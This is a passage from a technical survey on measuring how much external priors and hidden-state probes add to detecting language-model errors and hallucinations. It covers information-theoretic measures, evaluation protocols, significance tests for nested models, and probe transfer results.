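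The simulations that varied correlation in this way fit that calculation. Austin and Steyerberg ran theirs with correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 between the marker and the existing predictor, and the gain from adding the marker shrank as the correlation rose. In *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, the AUROC of two predictors combined instead rose with correlation, from 0.64 at −0.2 to 0.68 at 0.4, when both predictors' weights were held fixed and pointed in the same direction. A high combined AUROC is therefore not evidence that the second signal contributed much, and it has to be compared with the AUROC of the first signal alone.

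Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, instead varied ρ, the correlation between two estimators' errors. In their simulation, a person and an AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. The person stands in for the internal detector, and the AI system for the external prior. The two estimates are correlated even at ρ = 0, because both depend on the true value.

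The truth and both errors each had a standard deviation of 1.5. These settings determine the average squared error of an ideal forecaster, who knows exactly how the estimates relate to the truth.

| Error correlation ρ | Squared error, person alone | Squared error, person and AI | How well the user must know the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.125 | 0.450 | 25% |
| 0 | 1.125 | 0.750 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.125 | 1.066 | 90% |

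The AI system is equally accurate in every row, but it reduces the error by 60% in the top row and by 5% in the bottom row. Byun and Wilder prove that any signal that isn't completely redundant helps an ideal forecaster.

The last column is for a user who has seen many estimates from both sources but few true outcomes, and so doesn't know how closely the AI system tracks the truth. Byun and Wilder derive the condition under which relying on the AI system is guaranteed to help such a user. With these settings, the user has to be sure that the AI's covariance with the truth is at least the stated percentage of its actual value. When the errors overlap heavily, the user can gain little and must be almost certain of the prior's quality. In the simulation, they estimated the AI's weight from 500 labelled examples and halved it as a precaution. The gains were largest when the errors were negatively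 correlated and shrank as ρ rose.

Byun and Wilder also tried to change the correlation between human and model errors in real forecasts. People and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had predicted the results of 43 social science experiments. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation was 0.216, and adding the model's forecasts to the recalibrated human forecasts lowered their squared error from 0.00524 to 0.00510. They then prompted the model to predict in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The model's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the correlation fell to −0.338 and the error of the combined forecasts fell to 0.00490. The improvement is small, and this was the only one of 12 pairings of prompt and task that made the correlation negative.

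Overlap doesn't always reduce added information. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* describes simulations in which a second test generally added less when its results were correlated with the first test's among patients with the same disease status. But adding a second test that was not useful by itself still raised AUROC by 0.04, which the paper attributes partly to the correlation between the tests. Such a signal can help by tracking the other signal's errors. For example, if an internal score equals the truth plus noise, and a prior measures only that noise, subtracting the prior from the score recovers the truth.

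A more general design controls redundant, unique and synergistic information together. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) builds two data sources from a hidden variable they share and one private to each. A label that depends only on the shared variable makes the sources redundant, and a label that depends on one private variable gives the source containing it unique information. A label that depends on both private variables is meant to produce synergy, and mixing these rules gives intermediate cases. However, depending on both variables doesn't guarantee that the information is purely synergistic. Correctness in the sweep above also depends on two separate sources, s(X) and z, and each is informative alone.

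Sample size did not change the winner in the sweep, but it does affect whether a tester can detect a weak prior's contribution. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether a forecaster uses information missing from the recorded features. In one simulation, the forecaster had access to a hidden variable, but its squared error was 2.67, twice the 1.33 of an algorithm that used only the recorded features. The test detected the forecaster's use of the hidden variable in 94% of runs with 1,000 cases each. When Alur and colleagues also gave the test the hidden variable, leaving nothing to detect, it returned a false positive in 3% of runs.

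They then varied how much the forecaster knew. They arranged the cases in pairs with identical features and opposite outcomes, so the features could not predict the outcome, and set how often the forecaster correctly picked which case in a pair had which outcome. With 1,200 cases, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster who was right about 60% of the time. With 200 cases, the forecaster had to be right about 75% of the time for the same chance of detection. These success rates correspond to about 0.03 and 0.19 bits per case. A prior that adds 0.04 bits, like the one at strength 0.5, could easily go undetected in a test on 200 answers.

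## How is added information measured on real model outputs?

With real model outputs, researchers cannot set an external prior's strength in advance, so they estimate what it adds by comparing two detectors. Using labelled answers, they fit the best detector they can on internal features and another on the same features plus the prior. They then score both on held-out answers and take the difference between the scores as the estimate.

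Both detectors have to score the same answers. Belikova and Rykov point out that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the labels, metrics and mix of examples are sufficiently alike. If one paper reports an AUROC of 0.80 for a probe and another reports 0.84 for a verifier on different questions, the difference in questions could explain the entire gap.

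### What each metric measures

The table applies three metrics to the invented alarm and prior B from earlier.

| Metric | Alarm alone | Alarm and B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss (bits) | 0.717 | 0.634 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy, withholding answers above a 0.5 chance of error | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy, withholding answers above a 0.4 chance of error | 77.0% | 77.0% |

Only log loss estimates information. When an answer is wrong, a detector that gave it a 1% chance of being wrong has a loss of 6.6 bits, while one that gave it a 40% chance has a loss of 1.3 bits. The average loss on held-out answers reflects the remaining uncertainty about whether they are wrong, plus a penalty for the detector's flaws. The fall in log loss from adding the prior can therefore overestimate the conditional mutual information if the internal detector is badly fitted, or underestimate it if the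 combined detector is.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and cannot exceed 1. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes the resulting paradox in medicine, where a statistically significant marker often does not raise AUROC much, especially if the existing model already scores well. Accuracy is measured at a single threshold, which is why B improves it at 0.5 but not at 0.4.

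### Usable information and conditional probing

A signal computed from the internal features adds no mutual information to them, by the data processing inequality, but it can still help a real detector. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are of little use to anyone who can't decrypt them. Their alternative measure counts only the information that a given family of functions V, such as all logistic regressions, can extract.

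Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average log loss that any function in V can achieve when predicting correctness Y from X. The usable information that a prior Z adds is then

I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z)

This is the formula for conditional mutual information with the best member of V in place of the ideal forecaster. If V contains every possible function, the two quantities are equal.

Suppose the internal features are two independent fair coin tosses, and an answer is wrong exactly when they differ. The features determine correctness, so no prior can add mutual information. But a logistic regression on the two tosses can do no better than predict a 50% chance of error for every answer, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Adding a prior that is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 when they match reduces that loss to zero. The prior therefore adds 1 bit of usable information for the regression, even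 though it is computed entirely from the internal features. It adds no usable information for a small neural network that can already compare the tosses.

The probability Qwen assigns to "1942" could help a linear probe on Llama's hidden states because the probe can't reproduce what a model with seven billion parameters computes. Any estimate of added information therefore depends on the type of classifier, which has to be reported with the result.

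Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turned this definition into an experiment. Researchers had often fitted one probe to a representation and another to a baseline, then subtracted the scores. This can give a negative result even when the representation contains something new. For example, a representation might encode a word's part of speech only when the word alone leaves it ambiguous. It would do worse than the word alone, since most words aren't ambiguous, but the two together would do better than either. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. With internal features as the baseline and an external prior as the addition, it measures

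Perf([X; Z]) − Perf([X; 0])

Perf is performance on held-out data, the brackets join two lists of numbers, and 0 is a list of zeros as long as Z. The zeros carry no information and keep the inputs the same size. When Perf is the negative of log loss, the difference estimates I_V(Z → Y | X).

Conditional probing changed one of Hewitt and colleagues' own findings. They measured part-of-speech information in ELMo, a language model with two layers above its basic word representations. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper one, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent drop between layers was therefore in information that the word representations already supplied.

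In theory, usable information can't be negative, because the best function can give Z zero weight. But a classifier fitted to limited data doesn't always find that function. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), adding the generating model's hidden states to a detector built on black-box features lowered its AUROC range from 0.770–0.833 to 0.748–0.793. The paper attributes this to noise in the hidden states. The result shows that this classifier handled the extra inputs badly, but they could still contain usable information.

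### A full protocol: what hidden states add to a model's outputs

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports an unusually thorough comparison of this kind. It measures how much hidden states add to what is already visible in a model's prompt, text, token probabilities and repeated samples, which is the reverse of the question about external priors.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were each tested on two cybersecurity tasks. In identifier recall, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and supplies its catalogue number, such as CWE-79. A response counts as wrong only if it contains a number that doesn't exist in the catalogue. A real number for the wrong entry counts as right, so this task tests for fabrication rather than correctness in general. The other task is multiple-choice questions. Qwen produced 8,664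 usable recall responses, 8% of them wrong, and 1,750 usable multiple-choice answers, 18% of them wrong.

The output-side baseline has five blocks of information. The last two columns give each block's AUROC for Qwen when used alone.

| Block | Identifier recall | Multiple choice | AUROC, recall | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | the identifiers given | the letter chosen | 0.9826 | 0.4884 |
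| Surface form | length, format, number and position of identifiers | option lengths and word overlap | 0.6662 | 0.5329 |
| Text content | the full response | the text of the chosen option | 0.9286 | 0.5304 |
| Generation signals | token scores, agreement among samples, stated confidence | scores for the four letters, agreement among samples | 0.8023 | 0.8256 |
| Prompt context | the prompt | the question and all options | 0.6456 | 0.5783 |

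Li, Ma and Wang combined the blocks by stacking. They fitted a logistic regression to each block to condense it into one score, then fitted a final logistic regression to weight the five scores. They added the hidden states as a sixth score, produced in the same way, so the two final detectors differed by only one input even though Qwen's hidden state has 3,584 numbers. They trained the final regression on scores for answers that the block regressions hadn't been trained on. Otherwise, the regression for a block with tens of thousands of text features could memorise its training answers, and its score could receive far too much weight.

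The evaluation used five-fold cross-validation, repeated three times. The recall task has six responses per prompt, and all six stayed in the same fold. Otherwise, a detector could have been trained on one response to a prompt and tested on another that was almost identical.

The confidence intervals come from a paired bootstrap with 20,000 draws. Each draw is a random sample of prompts, taken with replacement, along with all the responses to those prompts. Both detectors' AUROCs are computed on each draw, and the interval is the middle 95% of the differences between them. An unusually hard draw lowers both AUROCs, so taking the difference cancels much of that shared variation.

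Li, Ma and Wang also checked the baseline itself. If the stack of five blocks performed worse than one of them alone, hidden states could seem to add information when they only made up for that loss. The stack therefore had to be non-inferior to every block, meaning that, with one-sided 95% confidence, its AUROC was no more than 0.02 below that of any block. They fixed this tolerance before looking at the labels. All four combinations of model and task passed. But Qwen's stack on multiple choice scored 0.8198, slightly below the 0.8256 of its generation signals alone, so about a fifth of the gain reported below only makes up for that difference.

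| Model and task | Output side | Hidden states | Both | Gain (95% interval) | Share of misranked pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) | 24% |

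On their own, hidden states scored highest on the recall task, but they added least to the baseline there, largely because the baseline was already close to the maximum AUROC of 1. The identity of the identifier alone gives an AUROC of 0.9826, and Qwen's full baseline reaches 0.9889, so even a perfect detector could add only 0.0111. The last column adjusts for this by dividing the gain by the gap between the baseline and 1, which is the share of wrong-right pairs that the baseline ranks incorrectly. The two tasks look much more alike on this measure.

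### How the result depends on the baseline

The gain from hidden states for Llama on multiple choice shrank when Li, Ma and Wang added its full responses to the baseline. The text block had contained only the chosen option, but Llama usually explains its choice, with a median response of 886 characters. The addition raised the baseline from 0.7465 to 0.7689 and the combined detector only from 0.8061 to 0.8075, so the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. About a third of the original gain had therefore come from cues in Llama's text. Qwen usually replies with a single letter, and its gain hardly changed.

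Removing the generation signals from the baseline had the opposite effect. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.5684, and the apparent gain from hidden states rose from 0.0289 to 0.2567. But the combined detector got worse, falling from 0.8487 to 0.8251. A large gain can therefore come from a poor baseline, and readers need the absolute scores of both the baseline and the combined detector to tell.

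The gain also depends on which classifier is applied to the hidden states. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network cut the gain to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. Many of the network's training runs hadn't converged, so this result applies only to that classifier and training budget. On recall, a different way of extracting the hidden states raised their standalone AUROC from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

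Another weakness of the recall results is that the same identifier can appear in both training and test data even when the prompts are kept apart, so a detector can learn that a particular number is fake and recognise it in the test. Li, Ma and Wang tried to separate the identifiers too, but shared prompts and identifiers linked 99.2% of the responses into a single cluster, so they abandoned that test. Instead, they divided the identifiers into five sets, tested on each set in turn, and redefined the labels and hidden states to match. Qwen's baseline was then only 0.8094, and hidden states added 0.0285. Although this is a different prediction task and its baseline failed the non-inferiority check, the result suggests that familiar identifiers may have masked much of what hidden states can add.

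Other checks changed the results less. A numerical fault had affected the generation signals for almost all of Qwen's recall responses, and rebuilding those features gave gains of 0.0028 on recall and 0.0273 on multiple choice. Li, Ma and Wang didn't run the same audit on Llama, and they treat its results as exploratory.

### Why the result can't be turned round

It would be a mistake to conclude that because hidden states add little to other signals on recall, other signals must add little to hidden states. Applying the chain rule in both orders gives

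I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;X|Z) + I(Y;Z) − I(Y;X)

Two signals add equal amounts to each other only if they are equally informative alone. In the table above, subtracting the hidden-state column from the combined column gives what the output side adds to hidden states. For Qwen this is 0.0467 on recall and 0.0195 on multiple choice, which reverses the ranking of the two tasks by what hidden states add to the output side.

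The output-side blocks aren't external priors either, because Li, Ma and Wang deliberately left out knowledge bases and second models. Their experiment therefore measures what one part of the internal evidence adds to another. A researcher could test an external prior by taking the combined detector as the baseline and adding the prior as a seventh score.

### Controls for testing an external prior

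A sound test of that kind needs five controls:

- a strong internal baseline that includes every internal signal the intended user can read;
- a shuffled copy of the prior, to show what gain a useless signal would produce;
- equal classifier capacity, meaning the same type of classifier, number of inputs and amount of tuning with and without the prior;
- data splits that keep each question, and each entity where possible, on one side;
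- a confidence interval on the difference between the detectors, computed on the same answers.

Researchers should refit the internal baseline on the same training answers as the combined detector. Schuit, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* (2018), assessed what a blood test adds to a model that predicts blood clots in the deep veins. Their estimate depended on whether they kept the existing model, revised its weights or built a new one. A probe trained on one dataset may give badly calibrated probabilities on another. If a tester refits only the combined detector, recalibration may lower the log loss, and the tester will wrongly attribute that improvement to the prior.

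A simple check on the baseline is to group answers with similar internal scores and test whether the new signal separates right from wrong within each group. *CLOSE* (2026) does this for models that sometimes mention absent objects when describing images. It groups the mentions by how confidently the model says, when asked, that the object is present. Within the groups, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77, and adding hidden states raised the range to 0.65 to 0.86. Here too the added signal is internal, but the check works for any signal. The groups must be narrow, because confidence still varies within a wide group, and a redundant signal could seem to add information by tracking that variation.

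An ordinary shuffle reassigns the prior's values to answers at random. This breaks the prior's link with both correctness and the internal features, so the shuffled prior is an unrealistic stand-in for a redundant one. In *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, Seshan, Gönen and Begg (2011) preserve a new marker's link with the existing predictors. They use linear regression to split the marker into a part that those predictors explain and a remainder. They shuffle only the remainder, add the explained part back, refit the models with and without the marker, and record the gain. Repeating this many times shows how large a gain to expect from a marker that has the same linear overlap with the existing predictors but adds nothing.

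Equal capacity is hardest to achieve when the prior is a long list of numbers, such as a verifier's hidden state. Stacking helps by condensing the list into one score. Trying ten verifiers and reporting the best one also favors the external prior, because part of the best verifier's lead is due to luck. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) studies this problem with medical indices. It chooses the best candidate again in every cross-validation fold, and finds that intervals are too narrow if they leave out the variation from this choice.

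Clean splits don't help if the wrong answers in a dataset are recognisable by their style. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examine datasets that insert ready-made right and wrong answers into the model's prompt. They compare hidden-state detectors with a control that uses only the wording of the answers. If the control does equally well, the detector may just be relying on differences in wording. The control performed at chance on datasets where the model wrote its own answers. A verifier given ready-made answers could also rely on differences in wording, so it would need the same control.

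### Significance tests for nested models

A detector with a prior and the same detector without it are nested models, because the first uses all the inputs of the second. Medical statisticians have studied nested models closely, since they often need to know whether a new blood marker improves on existing predictors. The usual test for comparing two AUROCs on the same patients, which DeLong and colleagues published in 1988, turned out to be misleading for them.

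Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated groups of 500 patients. When the new marker was useless, a test at the 5% level should have given a false positive in 5% of runs, but DeLong's test gave one in at most 0.6%. It also missed most real effects. For one weak but genuine marker, it found a significant result in about 10% of runs, compared with about 60% for a likelihood-ratio test on the same data.

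The likelihood-ratio test measures how much more probable the observed outcomes are under the larger model. Its statistic is twice the number of cases times the fall in average log loss, measured in natural-log units on the data used for fitting. With 500 answers and one added score, a fall of about 0.0055 bits is significant at the 5% level. If a logistic regression has the right form, the test would detect a prior that adds 0.04 bits to answers at even odds, as in the earlier simulation, in roughly nine out of ten samples of 200 answers. That is far more sensitive than Alur and colleagues' test, which doesn't assume a particular form.

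Seshan and colleagues explain why DeLong's test fails. It assumes that a useless marker is as likely to lower AUROC as to raise it. But a regression chooses the sign of the marker's weight to fit the data, so even a useless marker usually appears to help a little when the model is tested on the same data. The test also treats patients' scores as independent, although they all depend on the same fitted weights. In one simulation with a useless marker, the test statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23, instead of the 0 and 1 that the test assumes. *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve* (Heller, Seshan and colleagues, 2017) proves that, when the weights are chosen to maximise AUROC and the new markers are useless, the difference in AUROC doesn't follow a normal distribution, however large the sample.

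A separate test set removes the main faults, but DeLong's test then checks whether the two trained detectors perform equally well, not whether the prior adds information. These questions differ because a useless prior almost never gets a weight of exactly zero, so it adds a little noise to the combined detector and slightly lowers its expected AUROC on new answers. In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) defend DeLong's test for this setting and show that its false-positive rate is close to 5% when it compares two fixed models on independent data. That comparison is useful for choosing between finished detectors, but the likelihood-ratio test is better suited to checking whether the prior contains any added information.

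The likelihood-ratio test also has limits. Chen and colleagues found that its false-positive rate was 10% with only 90 patients and 16 markers. A tester who applies it to a stack should use internal scores from answers the probe didn't train on. The probe's scores on its training answers look too accurate, so using them would make the test understate what the prior adds.

Cross-validation can cause the opposite error, because each fold is also training data for the others and their results therefore aren't independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models with equal expected performance. On one dataset, DeLong's test gave false positives 21% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% after 30 rounds. Of the 210 biomedical studies the paper examined, 97% used a test that ignored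 the dependence between folds.

Zeng and colleagues address the problem by splitting the data at random into two halves, cross-validating separately in each, and repeating with new splits. The halves share no cases, so comparing their results shows how much the difference really varies, but each model trains on less data. Li, Ma and Wang avoided the worst version of the problem by averaging over their three repetitions instead of counting them as extra data. But their bootstrap kept the trained detectors' predictions fixed, so the intervals leave out the variation that retraining would cause and are probably somewhat too narrow.

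A significant result doesn't show that the gain is useful. Vickers and colleagues recommend first testing whether the marker is independently associated with the outcome, then estimating the increase in AUROC, and finally examining the effect on decisions. In Heller and colleagues' data on 206 patients with pancreatic lesions, recent weight loss was clearly associated with high-risk lesions (p = 0.006) but raised AUROC only from 0.794 to 0.813. When a result isn't significant, an interval for the change in AUROC shows how large a gain is still compatible with the data. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* reported such intervals after finding no significant contribution from any of its six blood indices.

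## What do a model's internal features already reveal about its errors?

A hidden-state probe is usually the strongest internal baseline to compare an external prior against. The prior is most useful when it catches errors that the probe misses.

### How a probe learns to predict errors

To train a probe, a researcher runs each labelled answer through the model, chooses a layer and a token, and saves the hidden state there, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe turns this list, h, into a probability of error:

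p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the log loss on the labelled answers, while the language model stays fixed. Some researchers use a small neural network instead of the weighted sum, in case the signal doesn't lie along a single direction.

How well a probe detects errors depends on which tokens it reads. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier evidence that signals of truthfulness are concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer. If a model gets a birth year wrong, for example, the error may lie only in the last two digits. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, designed their probe's training around this. They first penalise the probe for its error on every token. They then gradually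 shift to penalising only the highest-scoring token in each name, date or citation, so the probe can succeed by reacting to the wrong digits alone.

The labels came from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each such entity in a model's answers. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. The table gives AUROC for two Llama models, with the entropy of the token probabilities as an internal baseline that takes less compute.

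| Test set | Entropy, 8B | Linear probe, 8B | Entropy, 70B | Linear probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.742 | 0.854 | 0.712 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.689 | 0.864 |

The probe's lead is largest on long answers. On trivia questions, the smaller model's entropy beats the linear probe, so a prior tested there has to improve on a strong signal that takes little compute. Obeso and colleagues also trained small additions to the model's weights together with the probe. This raised AUROC on long answers to between 0.89 and 0.91, though it can change what the model writes. Even the best of these detectors caught only about 70% of fabricated entities in long answers while wrongly flagging 10%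 of the genuine ones.

### Confidence, familiarity and difficulty

A high AUROC doesn't show which information a probe uses. Hidden states reflect how strongly the model favours one continuation, how familiar the names in the question are, and how hard the question is. All three correlate with correctness, so a probe can score well by detecting any of them.

When a test pools answers to many questions, a probe can succeed just by detecting difficulty, giving every answer to a hard question a high error score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, therefore also compares right and wrong answers to the same question, since these share the same difficulty. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty. But they still separated right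 from wrong answers to the same question, so they carried some information beyond difficulty.

Internal features also seem to contain information that a probe could read but that a model doesn't express when asked how sure it is. *Not One Belief* cites Miao and Ungar's finding that a linear accuracy probe uses a direction nearly orthogonal to the one behind the model's stated confidence.

### Wrong answers that come from recall

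In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 12,293 fill-in-the-blank prompts based on facts in Wikidata, a public database.

Hallucinations can be divided into two kinds. In an associated hallucination, the model draws on a real association but gives the wrong answer. For example, it may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama is closely linked to Chicago, though the right answer is Honolulu. In an unassociated hallucination, the model may name a plausible city for an obscure person it knows nothing about.

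To classify each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the tokens that name the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A large change means the answer relied on the subject. They used the average change for correct answers as the cut-off and labelled wrong answers above it "associated hallucinations" and the rest "unassociated hallucinations". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

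They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of hallucination at a time, using 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples of each. The table shows the average AUROC over five random splits.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
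| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every detector works well on unassociated hallucinations and poorly on associated ones. Checks of agreement among samples also performed poorly on associated hallucinations, which resemble self-consistent errors in this respect.

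The last row, page views, is an external prior. It measures the subject's popularity without using the model, yet it succeeds and fails on the same kinds of error as the internal signals. We would expect this pattern if page views were redundant with those signals, because a probe that detects whether a subject is familiar to the model gains little from a separate measure of popularity. But Cheang and colleagues did not combine page views with a probe, so their results don't show how much page views would add.

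Correct answers and associated hallucinations overlap partly because of how the groups were chosen. The paper selected associated hallucinations for relying heavily on the subject, as correct answers do, so a probe on attention to the subject was bound to separate the two poorly. The paper acknowledges this and points out that disrupting other parts of the model also affects both groups alike. This evidence is useful but isn't fully independent, because those parts feed into one another. The best probe also scored 0.69 on Llama's associated hallucinations, which is weak but well above chance.

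An overall AUROC can hide this weakness because it averages over all the wrong answers. Associated hallucinations make up 16% of Llama's errors here, so a detector that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would still have an overall AUROC of 0.89. These hallucinations are also more common for subjects people are likely to ask about. They account for about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects but nearly 30% on the most popular.

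### Do probes transfer to new data?

Testing a probe on new datasets can help show whether it tracks truth or relies on quirks of its training set. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets. They used Gemma-2-2b, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B.

They suspected that ordinary probes learn cues such as answer length. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word correctly labeled the answer. Both words appeared equally often after right answers and after wrong ones, so answer length alone could not predict whether the label was correct. These probes scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on HaluEval and between 0.57 and 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. They beat ordinary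 probes in five of the six comparisons, although ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA itself for two of the three models.

This design still leaves some shortcuts. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe that predicts a match for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False" will be correct 70% of the time without detecting truth. It must combine both cues, as in the exclusive-or example, but the small neural networks that Bhandari and colleagues trained can do this. The transfer results are therefore stronger evidence than the balanced labels, though they don't isolate the effect of balancing because the two kinds of probe read different tokens.

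Obeso and colleagues report stronger transfer. Their probes were trained on fabricated entities but reached AUROCs of 0.845 and 0.864 on mathematical reasoning, which has no such entities. Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by other models, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. They seem to detect features of the text that several models represent, not just a state peculiar to the model that wrote it.

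These results are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues. Obeso and colleagues target fabricated names, dates and citations, and note that their method may miss false relationships between real entities, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. They also counted an entity as hallucinated when the web search found too little information to check it. A probe that detects familiarity would be scored as correct for flagging these obscure entities, whether or not the model had made them up.

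Other transfer results are less encouraging. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built simple probes by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right ones. In two small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles to each other. A direction learned on the science questions worked on related subjects but not on the misconceptions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked the negated statements almost perfectly backwards, but this fault disappeared in the middle layers. A poor choice of layer can make an internal baseline look much weaker than it is.

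In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested how well a detector transfers between languages. They translated TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into Arabic and kept 772 matching questions. They also used HalluScore, a separate Arabic set. The detector is a small neural network that uses changes in hidden states and attention from layer to layer, along with statistics of the token probabilities. The table shows its AUROC, with the training set before each arrow and the test set after it.

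| Model | English → English | English → Arabic | Arabic → Arabic | Arabic → English | Arabic → HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.699 | 0.507 | 0.647 | 0.573 | 0.545 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.700 | 0.433 | 0.789 | 0.439 | 0.657 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.660 | 0.718 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.715 | 0.634 | 0.794 | 0.664 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 0.597 | 0.706 |
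| Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | 0.734 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.865 |

For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in one language did about as well on the other as one trained in it. For SILMA, which its developers optimised for Arabic, a detector trained in either language did worse than chance on the other. So detectors transfer between languages for some models but not for others, and a user would need labelled answers in the new language to find out whether theirs does.

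The HalluScore figures are less reliable than they look because nearly all of the 206 answers in the test set are wrong. When Alansari and colleagues also trained Aya's detector on HalluScore, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.970 in all six runs. A detector that flagged every answer would get exactly that score if only 12 of the 206 were right. An AUROC of 0.865 based on about 12 right answers is very imprecise.

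### Why probes do worse on individual words

Probes get their weakest results when they are used to identify which words in an answer are wrong. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* uses RAGTruth, a benchmark of model answers written from supplied documents, in which annotators mark the passages that the document contradicts or doesn't support. The paper compares a linear probe with a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and can use information from neighbouring words.

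| Detector | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| Recurrent network on hidden states | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| Recurrent network on outside features | 0.770 | 0.833 |

The outside features still scored higher when the internal features came from the best layer. On a smaller test set of LLaMA's answers, the outside features scored 0.747. The best of the 32 layers scored 0.527 with a linear probe and 0.590 with a recurrent network, even though that layer was chosen using the test data.

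Most of the 33 outside features describe the text itself rather than a second model's reaction to it. These 20 features include whether a word also appears in the source document. Another seven come from a model that judges whether the source supports a sentence, and six come from TinyLlama, a small language model used to measure how surprising each word is. On the whole benchmark, the text features alone gave the recurrent network an AUROC of 0.832, and adding the other two groups raised it only to 0.845. TinyLlama's log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.549.

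The source document was also in the answering model's prompt, so comparing the answer with the document may add no information, in the strict sense of the data processing inequality, beyond what the full set of hidden states contains. But the comparison does provide usable information that these probes failed to extract. The paper concludes that the model's representations don't reliably encode whether it is hallucinating, but Obeso and colleagues' results show that this conclusion doesn't hold for token-level probes in general.

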